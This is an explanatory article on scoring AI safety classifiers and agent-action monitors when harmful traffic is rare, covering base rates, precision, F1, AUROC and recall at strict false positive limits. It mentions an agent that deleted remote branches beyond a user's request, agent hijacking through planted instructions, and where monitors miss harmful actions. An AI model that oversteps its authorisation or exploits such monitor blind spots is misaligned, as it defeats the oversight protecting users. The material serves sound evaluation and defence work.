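# Scoring safety classifiers when the harmful class is rare

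## What a safety classifier does and the four counts that score it

A safety classifier is a program that sorts an AI system's traffic into harmful and harmless. Companies that run chatbots and software agents put classifiers around the main model as an extra layer of protection, because training the model to behave well does not always work. To score a classifier, an evaluator runs it on cases with known labels and counts its mistakes. This is routine when the harm is common. When only one message in ten thousand is harmful, though, a classifier can get excellent summary scores even if it misses every harmful message or nearly all of its alerts are false. Much of the vocabulary comes from weather forecasters, who have worked on the same problem since they met it with tornadoes in 1884.

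Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares a classifier to the labeller behind an email spam filter. An input filter reads what the user sends, and an output filter reads what the model writes back. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that does both, judging the prompt first and then checking the reply as the model writes it, because some replies look harmless without the question. Other classifiers monitor an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks a coding agent's shell commands and web requests before they run. It is meant to prevent cases like one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server.

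Classifiers also differ in how they decide whether a message is harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts traditional classifiers, which infer the difference between harmful and harmless from thousands of labelled examples, with newer models that read a written policy and reason about whether a message breaks it. Both kinds are scored the same way.

### From a score to a flag

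Most classifiers produce a score first and then a decision. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free filter for developers. For each category of harm, the filter returns a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more confident, and a yes-or-no flag. In the worked example, a still from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

A threshold, which someone has to choose, turns the score into the flag. Google's *Safety and content filters* leaves that choice to the customer. The filter sorts its probability scores into four levels (negligible, low, medium and high), and the customer picks a setting. "Block few" stops only responses at the high level, "block some" adds the medium level, and "block most" adds the low one. A response that scores 0.95 for dangerous content falls at the high level, so all three settings stop it. A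 medium response gets through under "block few" but not under "block some", even though the response and the classifier are the same.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a detector of unsafe requests to models that handle both images and text, reports the usual result that a higher threshold leads to fewer refusals of innocent requests but lets more unsafe requests pass. The paper uses 0.4 to keep false refusals low and does not present that value as right for everyone. Any published score for a classifier therefore describes it at one threshold, unless the publisher says otherwise.

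### The four counts

Once the threshold is fixed, every case falls into one of four cells. The cells have the same names that the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, uses for yes-or-no forecasts such as "rain tomorrow".

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | hit (a) | false alarm (b) |
| **Not flagged** | miss (c) | correct negative (d) |

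Four rates come out of this table:

- The hit rate, H = a/(a+c), is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is 1 − H.
- The false positive rate, F = b/(b+d), is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags.
- Precision, a/(a+b), is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.
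- The base rate, or prevalence, (a+c)/(a+b+c+d), is the share of all cases that are truly harmful.

The pair of H and F at one threshold is the classifier's operating point.

The denominators are easy to confuse. H is calculated only from the harmful column and F only from the harmless one, so neither changes when harmful cases become rarer, as long as the mix of cases within each column stays the same. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it does change. Meteorologists' terms are also easy to confuse, because "false alarm ratio" means b/(a+b), which is 1 minus precision, while "false alarm rate" means F. The Joint Working Group illustrates both with an invented year of rain forecasts that has 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. The 38 false alarms give a false alarm ratio of 38/120, or 32%, and a false alarm rate of 38/260,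 or 15%.

Published results often fill in only part of the table. Anthropic reports that its monitor of agent actions had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That is roughly 40 false alarms in one dataset and 9 misses in another. Because the two datasets were assembled separately, readers can't calculate the monitor's precision (hits divided by flags) without a base rate.

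Cunningham and colleagues report a different measure, the flag rate, which is (a+b) divided by the sum of all four counts. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. If almost all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. The flag rate does not show how many of the 500 were harmful or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

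The base rate is a property of the set of cases, not the classifier, and it can be very different in a test set than in real traffic. Anthropic tested its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons on a few hundred synthetic prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a miss, the misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, which means about 73% of the test set was harmful. In real traffic, where harmful conversations are rare, the classifier did raise false alarms, flagging some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East.

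### How rare the harmful cases are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known public figures. It estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or indirect signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

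Small shares of more than 800 million weekly users are still a lot of people. The Australian Psychological Society puts the first group at 560,000 and the group with signs of suicidal planning at 1.2 million. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages, so a base rate for users does not show how often a filter that reads single messages will receive a harmful one.

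OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change all of these estimates considerably, and it expects the estimates to change as its definitions and methods develop. It also acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

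### A million messages

The running example from here on is an invented filter that checks 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. This base rate of 0.01% matches OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. The filter has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
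| **Not flagged** | 10 | about 994,900 | about 994,910 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, which is about 5,000. Its precision is 90/5,090, or about 1.8%, so it flags about 55 harmless messages for every harmful one. The filter labels 99.5% of all messages correctly, but a filter that never flags anything would label 99.99% correctly.

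The example illustrates OpenAI's warning. Someone who reported the share of messages flagged as the prevalence of harm would report 0.51%, about fifty times the true figure. If a small retraining then lowered the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.4%, the number of flags would fall by about 1,000, ten times the number of harmful messages, even if what users wrote had not changed. Estimating prevalence properly requires human labels on a sample of traffic as well as the classifier's flags.

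The same calculation works for any classifier. Take N messages with base rate p. There are pN harmful messages, and the classifier flags a share H of them, so it scores HpN hits. There are (1 − p)N harmless messages, and it flags a share F of those, so it raises F(1 − p)N false alarms. Precision is hits divided by all flags, and N cancels:

Precision = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, which here is the flag. With the example's numbers, it gives 0.00009/(0.00009 + 0.0049995), or 1.8% again.

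Dividing hits by false alarms gives a version that is easier to do in one's head:

hits / false alarms = (H/F) × p/(1 − p)

H/F is 0.9/0.005 = 180, so a flag multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 180. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 55.

The formula also shows that a large gain in precision has to come from a lower false positive rate. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would increase it to about 15%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine false alarms in every 100,000 harmless messages.

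The rain forecasts are worse than the filter on both rates, with a hit rate of 78% and a false positive rate nearly thirty times as high. Yet their precision is 68%, because it rained on 105 of the 365 days.

### Three questions for one filter

Whether the filter in the example is any good depends on which of three things the person asking wants to know, and no single number measures all three.

They may want to know whether the filter can tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Forecasters call this discrimination, and it shows in the gap between H and F. With H at 90% and F at 0.5%, the filter does this well, whatever the base rate.

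Whether the alerts are usable depends on precision and on what happens after a flag. At a minute per alert, a reviewer would spend about 85 hours on the 5,090 flags to find 90 harmful messages. A precision of 1.8% would be indefensible if each flag suspended an account, but it may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second, more careful check. OpenAI uses such a check in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers with a high hit rate select content for a slower reasoning model to review. Anthropic's monitor of agent actions also has two stages. The first wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second lowers that to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on the 52 dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. When a false alarm survives both stages, the agent usually has to retry once.

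Or they may want to know how many harmful messages get through, which is the miss rate times the base rate times the volume of traffic. The filter misses 10 harmful messages in a million messages, so it would miss 10,000 in a billion. This count can get worse while precision gets better. If the number of harmful messages in the million doubled to 200, the same filter at the same threshold would miss 20, and its precision would rise to about 3.5%.

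The number of misses is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the miss rate depends on which harmful cases the evaluator had available. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a later version of the same product blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with paid testers, and missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. The company warns against treating that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. In live use, nobody has a list of the harmful cases to check against. The ten misses in the running example are among the 994,910 messages that the filter passed, so a team that reviews only its alerts will never see them.

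## Summary scores that hide a complete failure on rare harms

Published results for safety classifiers usually lead with a single number, such as accuracy, recall, F1 or the area under a curve. One way to check such a number is to calculate it for a hypothetical classifier that is useless against a rare harm. If that classifier scores about as well as a working filter, readers can't tell from the number whether a classifier works against that harm.

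### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly, (a+d)/(a+b+c+d). In the running example, the filter that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99.99% and the working filter has 99.5%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the filter that catches no harmful cases.

The reason is easier to see with accuracy written in terms of the two rates and the base rate p:

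accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

When the harmful share of traffic, p, is 0.0001, the hit rate can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy on real traffic therefore depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, F, and is nearly equal to 1 − F. John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate.

Many benchmark builders avoid this by using equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Accuracy is then the plain average of H and 1 − F, and a filter that flags nothing scores 50%. But an average of two rates doesn't show which one is bad. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma-2-9B had similar accuracy, at 84.7% and 82.7%, but GPT-4.1-mini missed 24.9% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Gemma missed 7.5% and wrongly flagged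 27.2%. If those rates held for the million messages in the running example, GPT-4.1-mini would miss about 25 harmful messages and raise about 57,000 false alarms, while Gemma would miss about 8 and raise about 272,000.

Other models in the same test differed more. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items on average, including every harmless item in Ethics, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items. The direction of the errors can also depend on which letter means "flag". Hu had the models answer "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it, then swapped the letters. On Ethics, OLMo missed 80% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones before the swap, and missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73% after it. Its accuracy works out to roughly 60% both times.

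### Pooled and averaged recall

Some evaluators emphasize recall, the hit rate, because they think a miss does more damage than a false alarm. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* takes this view in comparing 14 models on 79,331 samples from eight categories of harm. The best model, Qwen Guard, has a recall of 83.97%. But recall alone is the easiest of these scores to game, since a filter that flags everything gets 100%.

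Pooling harm categories is a less obvious way to hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful items, 20 of which are about one rare and serious harm. A filter that misses all 20 but catches 98% of the other 980 catches about 960 items, so its pooled recall is 96%. Pooled recall is the average of the recalls in each category, weighted by the category's share of the harmful test items, so a category with 2% of the items can lower it by at most 2 percentage points. These weights don't reflect how serious a harm is or how common it is in traffic, and a category may be small only because its examples were hard to collect.

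Giving every category equal weight helps somewhat. With eight categories, the same filter would average about 86%, which is low enough to make someone ask why. But a filter that catches 86% of every kind of harm would get the same average. The 16% of harmful content that Qwen Guard missed is ambiguous in the same way, because the misses could be spread evenly or could include everything in a small category.

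Uneven results like this are common. OLMo's miss rate in Hu's data ranged from 16% on one benchmark to 94% on BeaverTails, which covers a broad range of harms. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier, missed 50% of harmful items on average and most of those in BeaverTails. Its written policy covers only four types of harm, so anyone who read the documentation could have predicted the gap, but a customer who saw only the average would not know where it was.

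### F1 and the averages on leaderboards

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are high. In terms of the four counts,

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 leaves out the correct negatives, d, so a classifier gets no credit for the harmless messages it leaves alone. A filter that flags everything has no misses, pN hits and (1 − p)N false alarms, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as a baseline that any detector ought to beat. On a balanced test set the baseline is 0.67, which some readers would take as the score of a mediocre but working classifier.

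At a base rate of 0.01%, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 score of only 0.0002, so F1 exposes this failure on real traffic but hides it on enriched test sets, which are the source of most published F1 scores. The working filter in the running example would score 0.94 on a balanced set and 0.035 on the million messages, with the same hit rate and false positive rate on both. An F1 score therefore means little without the share of harmful items in the test set.

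On the hardest images in *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the detector with the second-highest F1 (0.68) wrongly flagged 59% of real photographs. Another detector flagged fewer than 1% of real photographs and was the best at ranking images, but came fifth on F1. *REALIS* advises reading F1 together with the false positive rate. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers (also called guardrail models), however, calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgement, although it also defines false positive and false negative rates.

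Leaderboards often average F1 over several datasets, which adds another problem. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses as its headline score the average F1 over three datasets, weighted equally so that the largest doesn't dominate. Two of them are ToxicChat, with 5,083 real prompts, about 7% of them toxic, and XSTest, with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words. A classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest, so the average combines scores with very different baselines. Equal weighting also makes each XSTest prompt count about eleven times as much as a ToxicChat prompt.

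A guardrail that scores 0.90 on the other two datasets and flags every prompt in XSTest would still have an average F1 of 0.81, even though it would block all 250 of the safe prompts XSTest includes to catch overblocking. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that F1 doesn't show where the errors come from, and it publishes a second chart with the share of unsafe content caught and the share of safe content allowed. The second chart is more useful for choosing a product.

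Hu's leaderboard uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 for finding harmful items with the F1 for finding harmless ones. This penalizes a filter that flags everything, which scores only 0.33 on a balanced set. But models that make opposite errors can still get similar scores, as GPT-4.1-mini (0.843) and Gemma (0.824) do.

### Average calibration error

Some classifiers give a probability of harm, and evaluators check whether those probabilities are well calibrated. Of the messages given a 20% chance of being harmful, about 20% should be harmful. The usual summary is expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator sorts cases into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of cases classified correctly, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin.

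A filter that gives each of the million messages a 0.01% chance of being harmful has a calibration error of zero, because 0.01% of them are harmful, but it can't rank any message above another.

Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but also the highest miss rate. Its error was 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones, a gap that the overall score hides. Llama, which flagged nearly everything, had the reverse pattern, with an error of 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones.

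Pooling datasets can also make errors cancel. Guo and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, as a detector of ten kinds of AI misbehaviour. Its calibration error was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled. When each benchmark was measured separately, the median error was 0.168, compared with 0.074 for a perfectly calibrated model on the same small samples. The error within benchmarks arose mainly because Jev's average probability did not follow the base rate from one benchmark to the next. Someone using Jev to detect one rare harm would get the error for that harm, with no other benchmarks to offset it.

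### AUROC

All the scores so far except recall-only rankings depend on the mix of harmful and harmless cases, and most depend on a threshold. AUROC is popular because it depends on neither. To compute it, the evaluator moves the threshold from strictest to loosest and plots the hit rate against the false positive rate at each point. AUROC is the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

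A detector that gave its highest scores to 0.1% of harmless messages and ranked every harmful message immediately below them would have an AUROC of 0.999. It would catch no harmful messages until its false positive rate reached 0.1%, and then it would catch all of them. In the running example, 0.1% of the harmless messages is about 1,000, so a reviewer starting from the highest scores would read about 1,000 false alarms before reaching the first harmful message. The best precision at any threshold would be 100/1,100, or about 9%.

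One minus AUROC is the average share of harmless messages that score higher than a harmful one. Even at an AUROC of 0.98, a harmful message in a set of a million has, on average, about 20,000 harmless ones ranked above it. Precision can also be low when harm is less rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks.

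AUROC also can't show whether the threshold in use is sensible. In *REALIS*, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 caught only 12% of generated images because it scored almost all images, real and generated, below its threshold.

A team that tracks only AUROC can miss a large rise in false alarms after a model update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to about 150,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. AUROC never changed by more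 than 0.0058, because an update that shifts all scores by the same amount leaves their order intact.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

The usual alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The evaluator again tries every threshold but plots precision against recall. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the standard reason for preferring AUPRC when harmful cases are rare: a huge number of false alarms can still produce a tiny false positive rate, but they always lower precision.

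The detector with an AUROC of 0.999 has an AUPRC of about 0.05 on the million messages. Its AUPRC is 0.99 on a balanced test set, because there are far fewer harmless cases that could score above the harmful ones. AUPRC therefore reveals this failure only if the evaluator computes it at the real base rate. On a test set enriched with harmful cases, AUPRC can be as misleadingly high as AUROC.

Like AUROC, AUPRC doesn't measure how a model performs at a particular threshold. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guardrail model to Taiwan, uses AUPRC partly because it doesn't depend on a threshold. That is reasonable for comparing two versions of a model, but customers use the model at a specific threshold. *TWGuard* also reports the false positive rate, because deployment showed that false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

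McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the standard advice altogether. They argue that rarity is the wrong reason to choose AUPRC, and their argument starts from a way of writing the two areas side by side:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of F(t)/Q(t)

Both averages are taken over the scores t of the harmful cases. F(t) is the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and Q(t) is the share of all cases that score above t. For the invented detector, F(t) is 0.1% at every harmful score, so the AUROC is 0.999. But Q(t) is only 0.10% to 0.11%, so F(t)/Q(t) stays above 0.9 and the AUPRC is close to zero.

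Apart from the fixed factor for the base rate, AUPRC differs from AUROC only in the division by Q(t). Because Q(t) is smallest at the highest scores, AUPRC gives most weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping any two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair is nearer the top. For example, moving the first harmful message from second place to first raises AUPRC about 10,000 times as much as moving the fiftieth harmful message from place 1,001 to place 1,000.

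Choosing models by AUPRC can be harmful when the traffic contains groups with different base rates. A third theorem shows that if one of two groups has a low enough base rate, and the model's probabilities are accurate for that group, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation of two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, repeatedly picking the change that most improved AUROC improved both groups. Picking by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version the other group got worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias grew as the base rates diverged. For a safety filter, the groups might be languages or topics. A team that picks models by AUPRC could keep improving on a topic where harm is common while not improving on one where harm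 is very rare.

They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for rare classes, 167 of which cited nothing for it. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how the model will be used, or when misses are much worse than false alarms. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the worse mistake and fairness between groups isn't a concern. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes the related point that AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC for rare events because it measures something different, not because AUROC overestimates performance.

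The objection correctly describes what the two areas measure, but it doesn't fully settle which one to use for a filter on live traffic. When one message in 10,000 is harmful and people must read every flagged message, a team can flag only a tiny share of traffic. Only the top of the ranking matters then, so AUPRC is closer to what the team needs. A first-stage filter that uses little compute and is meant to pass nearly everything harmful to a slower model is closer to the cases where those who raise the objection recommend AUROC. Neither area shows how many harmful messages the filter catches at a false positive rate the team can accept.

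### Recall at a limited false positive rate

Evaluators can reveal such a failure by setting the threshold to keep the false positive rate within a fixed limit, then reporting recall at that threshold. Privacy researchers adopted this practice some years ago, after a similar problem with averages. They were studying membership-inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined a simple attack that was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, where chance is 50%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. The paper also described a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUROC is only about 0.51, although the breach of privacy is complete for the people it identifies.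 The paper recommended reporting recall at very low false positive rates and plotting the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale so that this region is visible.

In *Reasoning's Razor* (October 2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues applied the same test to safety classifiers at Apple to find out whether a classifier does better when it writes out its reasoning before deciding. Earlier work had reported that it does, based on accuracy and F1.

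They tested two tasks. The first was labelling prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, on nine test sets drawn from eight benchmarks, including ToxicChat, HarmBench, BeaverTails and a set of model responses to XSTest prompts. The second was detecting answers that a source document doesn't support, on six datasets. The models were:

- five ordinary language models with no special training for the task (two from the Llama-3 family and three from Qwen2.5)
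- three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1)
- a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety classification, and two fine-tuned detectors of unsupported answers, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

Each model ran with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Unsafe" as against "Safe" at the moment of decision, or the equivalent pair of labels in the second task. For the fine-tuned safety classifier, the averages over the nine test sets were:

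| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by almost four points but cut recall at the 1% limit by about two thirds. The proportional loss grew as the limit got stricter. With reasoning on and the default threshold, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe content but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe content, which would be about 153,000 false alarms in a million harmless messages.

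The most extreme result was on the XSTest responses. With reasoning on, accuracy was 84.8% and AUROC was 0.894, but recall at the 1% limit was 0.0%. With reasoning off, accuracy was 95.7%, AUROC was 0.973 and recall was 78.2%. Reasoning therefore lowered accuracy on this test set, and the higher average came from other test sets. The reported recalls move in steps of about 1.3 points, which implies only about 78 unsafe responses, so a few safe responses with very high scores were enough to reduce recall to zero. Reasoning lowered recall at the 1% limit on all nine test sets.

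All nine models that Chegini and colleagues ran on the safety data, including the fine-tuned classifier, had lower average recall at the 1% limit with reasoning on, while seven of them had higher accuracy. QwQ-32B was 80.6% accurate with reasoning and 80.4% without, but its recall at the limit was 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without. Results were more mixed for detecting unsupported answers. Reasoning raised Lynx-8B's AUROC from 0.843 to 0.876 but lowered its recall at the limit from 46.5% to 35.4%, so AUROC would also have misled an evaluator. On one medical dataset, though, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at the limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model made very few false alarms on that dataset at its default threshold, so tightening the threshold could do little harm.

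Chegini and colleagues propose polarised confidence as the explanation. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier gave many items scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including many that it misclassified. Raising the threshold removes the false alarms in that range and keeps the harmful items that score above them. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the mistakes were as extreme as the correct answers. If 5% of safe messages score 0.99, along with most unsafe ones, no threshold can exclude those safe messages and still catch the unsafe ones. Accuracy can still improve with reasoning, because it depends only on which side of the default threshold each item falls.

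To see how this happens, they stopped the reasoning after each word or part of a word and recorded the model's probability that the prompt was unsafe. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over many false alarms, the probability rose steadily during the reasoning. Some rise was inevitable, because this average included only harmless items that the model ended up flagging. Comparing all the scores in the two modes gives better evidence. More safe items had very high scores with reasoning on, which lowers recall at a strict limit.

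Averaging the scores from the two modes recovered most of the lost recall in many cases. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain also helped, raising its recall at the limit on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, though classifying without reasoning was still generally better. Asking models to state their confidence as a number worked badly. QwQ-32B had zero recall at the 1% limit on several datasets this way, probably because it reused the same few numbers, which left too few places to set a threshold. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and a newer classifier may behave differently. An evaluator can check by running the same comparison, which needs only the scores and the labels.

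Recall at a fixed false-positive limit still leaves out the base rate. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) criticizes the privacy research that followed Carlini and colleagues for this omission. In the running example of a million messages, a 1% limit allows about 10,000 false alarms. At that limit, the fine-tuned classifier without reasoning would catch 40 of the 100 harmful messages, and about one in 250 flagged messages would be harmful. How strict the limit should be depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

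### What to ask for beside each score

| Headline score | Failure it hides | Score despite the failure | Number that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real traffic | Flags nothing | 99.99% at a base rate of 0.01% | Hit rate |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | Nearly all errors are of one kind | 85% and 83% for two models with opposite errors | Hit rate and false positive rate, separately |
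| Recall alone | Flags everything | 100% | False positive rate |
| Pooled recall | Misses one small category entirely | 96% | Recall for each category, with its number of items |
| F1 | Flags everything | 0.67 on a balanced set | False positive rate |
| Average F1 | Flags everything in one of three datasets | 0.81 | Both rates for each dataset |
| Average calibration error | Gives every message the same probability | 0, a perfect score | Hit rate, and calibration error on harmful cases alone |
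| AUROC | Catches nothing below a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.999 | Recall at a strict false positive limit |
| AUROC after a model update | False positive rate rises from 1% to 15% | Changes by less than 0.006 | False positive rate at the threshold in use |
| AUPRC on a balanced set | Catches nothing below a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.99 | Precision at the real base rate |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Nearly all flags are false | 40%, with one real flag in 250 | Precision at the real base rate |

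## Converting a benchmark result to the base rate of real traffic

Most published results come from enriched test sets, because at a base rate of 0.01% a team would have to label about a million real messages to find 100 harmful ones. The hit rate and false positive rate from an enriched set may still hold for real traffic, but an evaluator has to recalculate precision:

1. Take H and F from the test set, at the threshold the deployed filter will use.
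2. Choose a base rate p for the traffic, in the same unit as the test items (messages or users, for example).
3. Multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by H/F. The result, r, is the number of hits per false alarm. Precision is r/(1 + r), and 1/r is the number of false alarms per hit.

For the filter in the running example, with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, H/F is 180 at every base rate:

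| Base rate | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Precision | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 180 to 1 | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 20 to 1 | 95.2% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.8 to 1 | 64.5% | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 5.55 | 15.3% | 5.55 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 55.55 | 1.8% | 55.55 |

Precision is only four points lower on a test set with 10% harmful items than on a balanced one, so a somewhat more realistic benchmark gives little indication of how far precision falls at lower base rates. Half of the flags are false when the odds of harm equal F/H, which for this filter is a base rate of about 0.55%. Below that, each tenfold drop in the base rate cuts precision almost tenfold.

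The same step works when a publisher gives only precision and the share of harmful items in the test set. Suppose a guardrail has 95% precision on a balanced set. The odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 1 before a flag and 19 to 1 after it, so H/F is 19. At a base rate of 0.01%, that guardrail would raise about 526 false alarms for every hit.

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to programs that look for break-ins in system logs. Its example is a small site with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and its precision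 is about 2%. At the lower false positive rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them only reduces precision from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms well before precision fell to 2%, though the evidence came from power stations and paper mills because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Axelsson also calculated the chance that an event is harmless when no alarm sounds, which is close to 100% whatever the detector does and would be 99.998% for a detector that never raises an alarm.

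### When the two rates change

The conversion assumes that only the base rate differs between the test set and real traffic. More precisely, it assumes that within both the harmful and harmless classes, each kind of example is as likely in real traffic as in the test set (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). If this holds, the scores within each class have the same distribution, so H and F carry over. Real traffic often violates this assumption, and the resulting error can be as large as the one the conversion is meant to fix.

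*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Eight of the evaluations state what share of their mixed test sets were attacks or anomalies, and the shares range from 16.5% to 86.3%. None of the eleven varied the share to measure its effect on the results.

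The study's own tests used a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, with 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions in the test pool. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 was a logistic regression whose inputs were the tools the agent called and ten other features, such as session length. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it caught 77.1% and wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions, so H/F was only about 4. Its precision works out to 80% on the test pool, but 7.6% when 2% of sessions are attacked, which means 12.2 false alarms per hit.

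The 19.2% false positive rate is an average over two kinds of harmless session. The detector flagged 11.8% of the 600 ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the 225 that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks, a threefold difference with the same detector and threshold.

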